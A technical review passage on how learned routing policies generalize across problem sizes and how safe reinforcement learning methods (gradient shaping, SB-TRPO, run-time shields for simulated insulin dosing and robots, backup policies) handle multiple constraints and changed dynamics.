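*From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on routing problems with 20, 50 or 100 customers, keeping the area, vehicle capacity and range of demands the same. Because larger problems have longer routes, it compared each policy with one trained at the test size. Policies trained on 20 customers produced routes 5.2 percent longer than this baseline when tested on 100. Policies trained on 100 customers produced routes 7.8 percent longer when tested on 20, so training on large problems was not a substitute for training on small ones.

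The researchers traced part of each loss to the network's design. The policy summarizes a map by averaging its internal descriptions of all the locations. With 100 customers these averages are nearly identical from map to map, but with 20 they vary widely, so a policy trained on large maps receives unfamiliar summaries on small ones. Replacing the average with a learned summary cut this policy's loss on small maps from 7.8 to 6.9 percent. A policy trained on small maps spread its attention over too many customers on large ones, and rescaling the attention cut its loss there from 5.2 to 3.8 percent.

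Here too, a policy with a small gap performed poorly. Another network design reduced the loss from training on 20 customers and testing on 100 to 2.2 percent, but its routes were longer than the original policy's (25.7 against 25.4). The loss was small because the design also did poorly when trained on 100 customers.

Failures are much larger when the size changes more. Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, studied policies that start with a random tour and repeatedly replace two of its links. NeuOpt, an earlier policy trained on 100 locations, produced tours within 0.4 percent of the shortest length at that size. With 1,000 locations, its tours were 1,228 percent longer than the shortest, while a simple rule that always makes the best available swap, with no learning, produced tours only 10.7 percent longer.

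Garmendia's own policy, NICO, was trained on problems with at most 100 locations, and its solutions to problems with 1,000 were 1.1 percent above the optimum. It calculates the exact saving from each swap and learns only how to adjust the resulting ranking of swaps. Every version without this calculation did worse than the simple rule at 1,000 locations, while all those with it stayed within about 5 percent of the optimum. Expressing distances in a form that doesn't depend on problem size helped only when the policy also received the exact savings. Much of the failure therefore came from how the policies represented the problem.

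Smaller changes can do little harm. In *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026), a policy tested on problems twice the size of those it was trained on performed 0.5 to 4 percent worse than a policy trained at the larger size. Another option is to train on large problems. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026), Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt a network trained on small problems to instances with up to 10,000 locations. This requires only the length of each route, which is easy to calculate even when the best solution is unknown.

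A policy can also perform worse when a routing problem changes but doesn't grow. In *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the number of customers at 100 and varied only the vehicle capacity. POMO, a policy trained by reinforcement learning at a capacity of 50, produced routes 3.7 percent longer than a strong conventional solver's at that capacity. Its routes were 20 percent longer than the solver's at a capacity of 10 and 34 percent longer at 500.

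The looser limit gives the policy more freedom but also changes what a good route looks like. A vehicle can serve about two customers per trip at a capacity of 10, and nearly everyone in one long tour at 500. A version of POMO trained to plan a single tour was only 2.5 percent worse than the solver at a capacity of 500. Two other networks, BQ and LEHD, lost more performance at 10 than at 500, so neither tightening nor loosening the limit is always harder.

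Luo and colleagues varied capacity during training and gave the network separate modules for different capacity ranges, which reduced the average excess across seven capacities to 1.9 percent. At a capacity of 50, the excess was 3.8 percent, slightly worse than the 3.3 percent of the best network trained only at that capacity.

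## Experiments that add constraints

Routing software can exclude any customer who would overload the vehicle. A robot usually has no such guard against breaking its safety limits, so it has to learn which actions break them. Experiments with simulated robots show that adding a limit can make this learning fail, even when a good policy exists that meets every limit with room to spare.

### Tightening the limits

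An early set of experiments varied the strictness of constraints without varying their number. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) released a suite of simulated tasks designed to reproduce the difficulties of real systems. A cart that swings up a pole has three constraints, a walker and a four-legged robot have four each, and a humanoid has five. These include limits on the cart's position, joint speed and the force on the feet. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strict the constraints are.

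Stricter limits led to more violations, often in bursts as the cart swung back and forth. But the policies in this experiment ignored the constraints, so tightening the limits only made more of the same behavior count as a violation. The result therefore provides little evidence about how constraints affect learning.

The researchers then rewarded policies for meeting the constraints:

reward per step = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints met

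Violations dropped quickly as α increased, but task performance suffered when α was too high. Adding constraints without changing α also makes the task a smaller share of the possible reward. The task reward is at most 1 per step, so at α = 0.5 the humanoid can earn at most 0.5 for walking and 2.5 for meeting all five constraints. With a single constraint, it could earn at most 0.5 for walking and 0.5 for meeting the constraint.

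The suite also has a benchmark that combines delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing physics, but not constraints. At the easy settings, each difficulty alone left performance close to optimal, but together they cut the average return of one algorithm, D4PG, from 983 to 514 on the walker and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. Several mild constraints might compound in the same way, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

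### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how constraints interact during training. They compare the constraints' gradients. A constraint's gradient has one number for each parameter of the policy network, which shows how fast the expected cost would change if that parameter increased slightly. The cosine similarity of two gradients g₁ and g₂ measures how closely their directions agree:

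similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The cosine similarity of two constraints' gradients is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two constraints are redundant if the similarity is at least a threshold κ, conflicting if it is at most −σ, where σ is another threshold, and independent if it is close to 0. For example, suppose κ and σ are both 0.9. Constraints with gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so they are redundant. Constraints with gradients (3, 4) and (−4, −3) have a similarity of −0.96, so they conflict.

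Yao and colleagues describe a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In their example, the lane and collision constraints are redundant, while the lane and minimum-speed constraints conflict. These relationships depend on what the policy currently does. If the car is drifting towards a truck in the next lane, steering back helps satisfy both the lane and collision constraints. If a truck has stopped in the car's own lane, the car may have to leave the lane to avoid it, so these constraints conflict.

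Two rules can be redundant in this sense without one implying the other, in the way that staying half a metre from people implies staying 30 centimetres from them. Slowing down may help a car both obey a speed limit and stay on the track, but a slow car can still drive off the track. So it would be a mistake to drop the track limit altogether, even if its gradient currently matches that of the speed limit.

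Constraints can conflict and still leave a policy plenty of room to satisfy them all. A minimum and a maximum speed push a policy in opposite directions, but a car can easily satisfy both if they are 5 and 50 kilometres per hour, though it would struggle if they were 49 and 50. With Lagrange multipliers, the penalty for a constraint fades while the policy meets it comfortably, so at 30 kilometres per hour the wider pair of limits may not push the policy in either direction.

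### How they can spoil training

Yao and colleagues argue that the problems with redundant and conflicting constraints come from the way a policy learns while gathering its own data. They note that, in principle, simply averaging the constraint gradients should still lead to the best policy.

Redundant constraints can make the policy overcautious. Suppose driving faster would earn a car 3 more points of reward but add penalties of 2 points each for leaving the track and for speeding. Driving faster would still gain 1 point under either penalty alone, but it loses 1 point under both, so the car slows down. The multipliers on these penalties should fall once the car is well within its limits, but by then it may have settled into driving slowly and be collecting little data at higher speeds.

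Conflicting constraints can trap the policy near its starting behaviour. A robot that starts almost at rest is below its minimum speed, so the penalty pushes it to accelerate. Its first attempts may exceed the maximum speed or take it off the track, and the penalties for those push it to slow down again. It may never practise long enough to find a steady speed that satisfies all the limits.

### Four ways to combine constraints

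Yao and colleagues compared four methods. Each has a Lagrange multiplier for every constraint and scales that constraint's gradient by its multiplier. They differ in which of the scaled gradients they use to update the policy:

- Equal weighting adds all of them together.
- Random selection picks one constraint at random for each update. It is adapted from an earlier algorithm called CRPO.
- Worst-first selection picks the constraint whose cost is furthest above its limit.
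- Gradient shaping, the researchers' own method, filters out redundant and conflicting gradients and then picks one of the rest at random.

Gradient shaping works as follows:

1. Put the constraints in random order and make the first one a candidate.
2. Go through the others in turn. Add each one to the candidates unless it is redundant or in conflict with an existing candidate.
3. Pick one of the candidates at random.
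4. Multiply its gradient by the number of candidates divided by the total number of constraints, and use the result to update the policy.

Because the order changes every time, a constraint that the method skips in one update can still be chosen in another.

For example, suppose a robot has one boundary limit and nine nearly identical speed limits, and the boundary gradient is independent of the others. Random selection uses nine updates in ten on speed, so it may neglect the boundary. Gradient shaping always narrows the candidates to the boundary and one of the speed limits, and picks each half the time.

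In this example, the last step also multiplies the chosen gradient by 2/10. Equal weighting would apply all ten gradients at full strength, so gradient shaping penalizes the policy much less until the multipliers grow to compensate. The lighter penalty could help an overcautious policy explore, whether or not removing particular gradients is useful.

The paper's convergence guarantee is weak, so the case for gradient shaping depends on the experiments. The guarantee bounds the average squared length of the constraint gradient, which should approach zero as training settles. The bound includes G² times the average number of constraints the method removes per update, where G is the maximum length assumed in the proof for any constraint's gradient. If the method removes even one constraint per update on average, the bound is no better than that assumption, leaving the multipliers aside.

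### From two constraints to three

In the main experiments, a simulated ball, car or drone earned reward for following a circular path. The two-constraint version of each task had costs for crossing a boundary and for moving too fast. The researchers expected these two constraints to be redundant because a fast robot is more likely to cross the boundary. The three-constraint version added a cost for moving too slowly, which they expected to conflict with the speed limit.

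They trained each robot with four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG), all using Lagrange multipliers, and averaged each result over five random seeds and 20 test episodes. The table shows the average reward across the four algorithms, followed by the normalized cost. The normalized cost is the highest ratio of any cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means the policy broke at least one limit.

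| Robot | Constraints | Equal weighting | Random selection | Worst-first selection | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 | 250 / 1.10 |
| Ball | 3 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 | 293 / 0.77 |
| Car | 2 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 | 217 / 1.11 |
| Car | 3 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 | 197 / 0.72 |
| Drone | 2 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 | 367 / 0.92 |
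| Drone | 3 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 | 551 / 1.01 |

These averages come from the individual results for the four algorithms, because some of the averages printed in the paper are wrong. For the car with two constraints and equal weighting, the paper gives an average reward of 147.76, but the four results average 141.76. For the ball with three constraints and random selection, it gives 503.8 instead of 696.3.

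With equal weighting, adding the third constraint made the car much worse at its task and less safe. Its average reward fell from 142 to 22, and its normalized cost rose from 2.05 to 2.94. That rise understates the loss of safety, because most of the 2.05 comes from SAC, whose cost with two constraints averaged 5.57 with a standard deviation of 12.24. The other three algorithms averaged 0.88 with two constraints, which is within the limits, and 2.17 with three.

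Worst-first selection did reasonably well with two constraints but failed with three. Yao and colleagues suggest that it explores too little to escape the trap that conflicting constraints create. Random selection earned high rewards but broke the limits in every row of the table.

Like gradient shaping, random selection penalizes the policy more lightly than equal weighting does. With three constraints, it applies each gradient at a third of its full strength on average. Lighter penalties may therefore account for some of gradient shaping's higher reward, but they can't explain why gradient shaping kept costs lower than random selection did.

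Equal weighting failed on the three-constraint car task because of the training, not because the limits were too strict. With DDPG, gradient shaping reached an average reward of 215 on the same task with a normalized cost of 0.44, so the car could do well while using less than half of what each limit allowed. The Slater constant, which measures how much room the constraints leave, therefore can't have been very small compared with the limits.

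### Results on a different task

Yao and colleagues also trained two robots to reach a goal, this time using only PPO. With two constraints, the car's reward was 0.18 under equal weighting and 30.57 under gradient shaping, at almost the same normalized cost (1.12 and 1.11). The researchers chose these two constraints to be redundant, which suggests that training can fail without any strong conflict.

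However, the third constraint cut gradient shaping's reward on this task from 30.57 to 2.22, so the method does not always handle conflict well. The 2.22 may be a misprint, as the table gives 2.22 ± 5.20 for gradient shaping and −2.22 ± 5.20 for equal weighting. For a simpler robot, the third constraint seemed to help equal weighting, whose reward rose from 1.54 to 7.26 while its normalized cost fell from 1.03 to 0.85.

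### Is it the number or the conflict?

The third constraint both increases the number of constraints and introduces a conflict, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two worsened performance. Training the robots with only a minimum and a maximum speed would show the effect of conflict with just two constraints, and adding a third constraint that agreed with the original two would show the effect of having more constraints without a conflict.

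Comparing rewards between the two versions is also risky. If nothing else changes, adding a constraint can't raise the highest reward available, because any policy that meets all three limits also meets the original two. Yet gradient shaping's reward rose from 367 to 551 for the drone and from 250 to 293 for the ball. The two-constraint policies may have been far from the best available, and the minimum speed may have helped by discouraging the robots from standing still. Or the two versions may differ in some other way, such as the size of their limits or the scale of their rewards. Comparing methods on the same version avoids this problem.

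In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of constraints by adding speed and boundary limits similar to the ones the ball already had. Gradient shaping performed about equally well with 4 constraints and with 16. Equal weighting and worst-first selection failed to learn safe policies, while random selection again earned good rewards but broke the limits.

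Using near-copies makes this a fair test of how the number of constraints affects training, because near-copies barely change which policies are allowed. A policy that does well with 4 constraints should do almost as well with 16. But the test doesn't show how gradient shaping would handle 16 limits on different things, such as temperature, battery charge and the force on each joint. Those limits could conflict in many more ways and together allow far fewer policies.

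Poor tuning may also cause some of the trouble with near-copies. Under equal weighting, if the multipliers of 16 identical constraints all rise at the usual rate, the total penalty rises 16 times as fast as it would with one constraint. The penalty can then easily overshoot, as it could with a single constraint whose multiplier had 16 times the learning rate. Dividing each multiplier's learning rate by 16 would undo the effect. Real constraints are rarely identical, but if a study adds constraints without retuning the multipliers, its results may reflect the tuning as well as the difficulty of the problem.

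None of these experiments changed the robots' physics between training and testing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the physics of their robots, but separately from the constraints. They found that many trained policies failed completely and that training on a wider range of physics slowed learning.

### Other ways to handle several limits

When constraints conflict, a designer can decide in advance which matters most. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks a policy's objectives, so that the policy can't do worse on a higher one to do better on a lower one. For a car, staying on the track could rank above keeping a minimum speed. In one test, a cart had to raise a pole while staying inside a safe region. The ranked methods learned quite safe policies, as did two of the three constrained methods they were compared with. This test had only one safety objective,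 so it doesn't show how well ranking resolves conflicts between several safety objectives.

Another approach deals with each constraint separately. *Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into smaller ones and then adjusts the policy to satisfy each constraint. An AlphaGalileo press summary with the same title reports that the method earned higher rewards than existing algorithms while satisfying several constraints. Any method of this kind could still run into conflicts, since an adjustment that satisfies one constraint may break another.

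### When the limit is zero

The methods above usually tolerate a small amount of cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) considers cases where no cost is acceptable, such as when a robot could hit a person. The usual multiplier update works badly here because the cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease. For the same reason, no policy can satisfy the limit with a margin, so the Slater constant is zero.

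If every constraint limits its cost to zero, a designer can replace any number of them with a single constraint that limits the sum of the costs to zero. This works because costs are never negative, so their sum is zero only when each of them is zero. Finding a policy that satisfies the single constraint may still be hard. Wagner and colleagues' method uses a single cost.

The algorithm was designed to fix a weakness in an older one, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO limits each policy update to a range of changes called the trust region. If no policy in this region has zero cost, CPO reduces the cost as much as it can and ignores the reward.

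Wagner and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example. A robot earns a reward for entering a room, but one of the two actions available inside causes an accident. The best policy is to enter and take the other action. At first the robot sometimes takes the dangerous action, so entering more often would increase the risk. CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter, even after it has become much safer inside. If the robot starts by entering 10 percent of the time, it can never earn more than a tenth of the best possible reward.

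SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. The rest of the permitted change can go towards learning the safe action or earning more reward. The algorithm calculates the best step for reward and the best step for reducing cost, then mixes them. For example, if the best cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the required fraction is 0.7, the update has to lower the cost by 1.4. If the best reward step would raise the cost by 1, a mixture of 20 percent reward step and 80 percent cost step changes the cost by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4.

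In a finite MDP, an idealized version of this method converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost, if the required fraction is below 1. The practical version uses approximations and has a weaker guarantee that holds only for sufficiently small steps. Wagner and colleagues report high safety and strong task performance on a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

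### Measuring costs with thousands of simulators

A policy can also break its limits because the training algorithm estimates the policy's costs poorly. To save time, researchers often run thousands of simulators at once and update the policy after only a few steps in each. But a limit usually applies to the total cost of an episode, and a short batch may not contain any complete episodes.

In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) addressed this by starting the simulators at different points in the episode, so that each batch includes data from the beginning, middle and end. The algorithm combines these data to estimate the cost of a whole episode. They also added a safety buffer to the estimate, a practical version of the stricter target that theory recommends when costs are uncertain.

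They tested the method with CPO on a car that had to reach a goal while keeping its average cost per episode below 25. Each simulator ran for 10 steps between updates.

| Simulators | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Same starting point | 29.1 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | Different starting points | 25.1 | 28.6 |
| 2,000 | Different starting points and a buffer | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| 8,000 | Different starting points | 32.2 | 26.5 |
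| 8,000 | Different starting points and a buffer | 29.6 | 21.1 |

With 2,000 simulators, the buffer brought the cost below the limit but reduced the reward by 26 percent. With 8,000, it reduced the reward by only 8 percent. This fits the theory, in which more data allows a smaller buffer. The results in the table use the costs that the simulators recorded directly. A second version, which used a neural network's estimates of future cost, sometimes exceeded the limit even with the buffer.

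The experiment had only one constraint. Lim and Yoo warn that adding buffers to several constraints could make a policy too cautious to learn well. The risk is greatest when the constraints conflict and leave little room, as the drone's limits on close steps and high steps did.

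## Safety-trained policies under changed dynamics, and shields

A person with diabetes may need insulin to keep blood glucose from rising too high, but too much can push it dangerously low. The right dose depends on how the patient's body absorbs food and responds to insulin. This differs between patients, and a controller can't observe it directly. Insulin dosing is therefore a useful test of whether a policy that learned to respect safety limits under one set of dynamics will also respect them under another.

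### Eight algorithms and unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test in a simulated clinic with ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. They simulated each patient with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and with type 2, in which it makes some but responds to it weakly. They simulated type 2 both with and without an insulin pump. Every five minutes, the policy received 14 numbers, such as a noisy glucose reading and the time since the last meal, and recommended a dose of insulin and an amount of food. The simulator rejected some clearly unsafe recommendations, such as insulin when the reading was below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

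The researchers compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. With each algorithm, they trained a separate policy for every combination of age group and diabetes type, on a single patient for five million steps. They then tested each policy on the nine other patients in the group without further training. Because each policy was trained on only one patient, every other patient was strictly out-of-distribution, even one with a similar physiology.

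All the policies trained with one cost function that penalized both low and high glucose, but the researchers judged them by clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index averages a penalty that is zero at about 112 mg/dL, rises to about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and keeps rising outside that range. In the table, "Lag" marks a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier.

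| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
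| TRPO-Lag | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range. For CPO, the loss was about two and a half hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe control. The seven algorithms met both standards on the training patients but neither on the unseen ones. The eighth, PCPO, lost no time in range because it had never learned to control glucose in any patient.

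### Other explanations for the drop

Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, which gave errors more time to build up. The longer episodes probably don't explain the gap in scores, because the researchers mention in an appendix that they also ran the training patients for seven days. They did not test the effect of episode length separately.

The unseen patients may also have been harder to treat. The researchers could have checked this by training a policy on each of the nine test patients, as Witty and colleagues did with the edited Amidar boards. Without that comparison, the table can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of difficulty.

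The evidence from Kwon and colleagues supports the claim that a policy trained on one patient often controls other patients less well. It doesn't establish their broader claim that the gap comes from "a structural limitation of training-time constraint enforcement". In Procgen, the gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, and the same might happen with more training patients. The comparison included no unconstrained algorithm, so it doesn't show whether safety-trained policies lose more performance than others do. The clinical measures also don't show directly how often the policies exceeded the cost limit they were trained under.

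### How the predictive shield works

The researchers then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations at run time and leaves the policy itself unchanged. To be useful for a new patient, the shield has to predict how that patient's glucose will respond. Its prediction model learns a shared set of glucose curves in advance. For each patient, it then finds the weighted combination of curves that best fits the recent data, by choosing the weights w that minimize:

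‖Gw − y‖² + c‖w‖²

G contains each curve's predictions for recent periods, y contains the changes in glucose that followed, and c is a constant that limits extreme weights. The weights come from a single calculation, so the model can adapt to a patient without retraining.

What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours rescue food, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalizes every dose of insulin.
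2. From 60 up to 80, it makes no predictions. Small amounts of noise in this range had made it recommend food again and again.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most probable, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts how glucose would change after each combination.
4. It penalizes any combination that would take predicted glucose below 80 or above a threshold set somewhat under 180. If it flags none of them, it leaves the policy's choice alone.

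Another rule, which doesn't use predictions, penalizes all but the two lowest dose settings whenever glucose is between 70 and 180. The results don't separate the effect of this rule from the effect of the predictions.

A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the policy gives an unsafe action a probability of 90 percent and a safe one 10 percent, a penalty of 5 lowers the unsafe action's probability to about 6 percent, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 0.04 percent.

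### A guarantee that depends on the predictions

The shield's guarantee starts from an assumption about prediction error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the period it predicts. If the lowest predicted value for an action is at least 70 + ε, then:

true glucose ≥ predicted glucose − ε ≥ 70

This holds with probability at least 1 − α. The shield's threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10. The same argument applies in reverse to high glucose.

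Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 because it is about twice the model's typical error (root mean squared error) of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out days of simulated data. The model did much worse on unseen test patients. Its average absolute error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. These averages include underestimates as well as overestimates, so they don't contradict the assumption. But where the average error is 30, overestimates of more than 10 are unlikely to be rare.

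The prediction model therefore also has a generalization gap. Its average absolute error on the held-out days was only 2.8. Fitting the weights to each patient, instead of using one average set for each type of diabetes, reduced the error on unseen patients by 1 to 10 percent, so most of the difficulty in predicting new patients remained.

The guarantee also covers only actions that the shield has checked and permitted. The policy can still choose an action that the shield has penalized, or one that was too improbable to be among the candidates. The evidence for the shield is therefore its performance in the simulator.

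### What the shield gained

The largest improvement was 14.15 points of time in range, for PPO-Lag on type 2 patients with a pump. CPO gained 13.54 points on the same patients. The paper's abstract highlights gains of 13 to 14 percent for these two algorithms, but their average gains across all three patient types were 8.9 points for PPO-Lag and 7.8 for CPO.

The reported average gain for type 1 diabetes is 6.08 points, which appears to leave out CUP and PCPO, both of which got slightly worse. The other six algorithms average 6.06 points, and all eight average 4.5. For type 2 diabetes, all eight average 7.8 points for patients with a pump and 4.4 for those without one.

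The shield did little for PCPO because it can only adjust the policy's action probabilities. If a policy rarely proposes a sensible dose, the shield has few good options to make more likely.

The researchers also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules. It forces rescue food when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and usually forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250. The table shows results for unseen type 1 patients.

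| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules reduced low glucose but increased high glucose, which lowered PPO-Lag's time in range. Yet they left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield did in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The study's cost function penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose because low glucose is more dangerous in the short term. A doctor who cared mainly about avoiding low glucose might prefer the fixed rules, even though the predictive shield did better overall.

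For some type 2 patients without pumps, the predictive shield made glucose more variable. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose by 4.4 points with PPO-Lag, 5.0 with RCPO and 5.5 with TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue food caused this by raising glucose suddenly. That explanation fits the PPO-Lag results, where low-glucose events fell from 17.4 to 9.4 percent while high-glucose events rose from 0.3 to 1.8 percent.

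In a separate test, the researchers varied how many of the recommendations simulated patients followed. Averaged across the eight algorithms, the shield's gain was 4.9 points when patients followed every recommendation, and 3.2 points when they followed either three-quarters or half. Even with full compliance, CPO gained only 3.5 points, less than half its average gain in the main results. The researchers don't explain the difference. Each figure comes from three training runs, so the gain for any one algorithm may be unreliable.

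The shield also made simulations take 33 to 41 times as long. That slowdown may be acceptable when the policy acts every five minutes, but it would be a serious problem for a drone that adjusts its rotors several times a second.

### Shields for robots with hidden physics

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used a much faster shield on two simulated robots. The robots had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or follow a circle while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. In each training episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In most tests, the factors were outside that range, either from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5.

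Like the glucose model, the robots' prediction model fits weights to recent observations. The policy receives these weights too, so it can change its behaviour along with the shield. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict where each would take the robot over the next step or two.
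3. Subtract a buffer from each predicted safety margin. The buffer grows when recent predictions have been poor.
4. Pick at random from the safest few actions that still have a positive margin. If there are none, take the action with the largest margin.

The buffer comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a bound that new errors should exceed only a chosen fraction of the time. The researchers set this fraction, δ, to 2 percent. Their theorem then says:

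average rate of violations ≤ δ + ε̄ × (1 − δ)

Here ε̄ is the fraction of steps in which the shield finds no action it can predict to be safe. If that fraction is 5 percent, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 6.9 percent. Even if the shield always finds such an action, the bound allows violations in 2 percent of steps. This is not a demanding standard, since unshielded RCPO stayed below 2 percent during training in five of the eight combinations of robot and task.

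The shield also has a warm-up period during the first 100 steps of each episode, when it collects prediction errors but does not yet apply the buffer. The robot has the least information about its new physics during these steps.

Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with an extra training term that discourages actions with a high long-term cost. They report that this combination balanced return and safety better in the changed conditions than six other algorithms did, even though those algorithms received the true physical parameters as inputs. CPO was among those that kept costs low by sacrificing return.

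The benefit was less consistent within the training range. The researchers tried the combined method with 5, 10, 20 and 50 sampled actions on each of eight combinations of robot and task. It had a lower violation rate than plain RCPO in 19 of these 32 cases, including seven of the eight with 50 samples. The researchers blame the uneven results on prediction errors, which can make the shield rank the wrong action as safest.

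In an experiment that bears more directly on complexity, they trained six existing algorithms with fixed physics and again with physics that varied between episodes. For the simpler robot, varied physics cut the total return from 25.87 to 16.49 and raised the total cost from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the policies were given the parameter values. Variety therefore made it harder both to earn reward and to stay safe, whereas more varied levels had made many Procgen games easier to learn. A policy trained with varied physics may still cope better with new physics, but this experiment didn't test that.

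The robots' shield added only 5 to 45 percent to the running time, mainly because it checks one or two steps ahead instead of up to 24. This short lookahead also means that it can't react to danger that develops slowly. For example, a drone that has picked up too much speed may have no safe action left by the time a hazard is one step away.

### Learning with a safe policy in reserve

A policy could also keep learning after the dynamics change. The risk is that it will break its limits while it experiments. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, reduce this risk by keeping a cautious older policy in reserve. That policy might come from a simulator that doesn't quite match the real system. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only while this condition holds:

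cost so far + pessimistic forecast of future cost < limit

The forecast assumes the new policy takes its next action and the cautious policy chooses every action after that. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, which SOOPER estimates from how much several neural networks disagree. Suppose the limit is 10 and the episode has already accumulated a cost of 6. The new policy may take its next action if the forecast is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if the forecast is 5. As SOOPER collects data, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and SOOPER allows the new policy more actions.

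The new policy trains in a learned model of the system. If the cautious policy would have taken over during an episode, the episode ends there, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to collect. Training therefore favours routes that avoid a takeover, provided that they yield more reward.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe under the true dynamics, and the model's uncertainty estimates to be wide enough to include those dynamics. In the diabetes results, a policy that was safe for one patient was often less safe for the next, so the first requirement can't be taken for granted. SOOPER's cautious policies came from training methods designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar dynamics, which makes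 them more likely to meet that requirement but doesn't guarantee it.

In five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout training and did at least as well as every other method that also stayed within the limit. The researchers then used it to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. All of these results concern a single limit on expected cost.

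### Backup policies with a proof

The robots' shield can run out of safe actions because it never checks whether the robot will have a way out later. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by making sure that an escape route always exists. Their method, PS2-RL, has three parts:

- A simple controller keeps the system inside a small region around a balanced state. For a drone, this could be a region around a steady hover. A mathematical proof certifies this controller.
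- A learned backup policy tries to bring the system into that region within a fixed time, without leaving the safe states on the way.
- The main policy pursues the task. At each step, the method replaces its action with the closest one that keeps the backup route open.

The method simulates the route the learned backup policy would take from the current state and checks that it stays safe and ends in the certified region, so the policy doesn't need a separate proof. If the system starts in a state from which the backup works, the backup policy's action always passes, so at least one action is allowed at every step.

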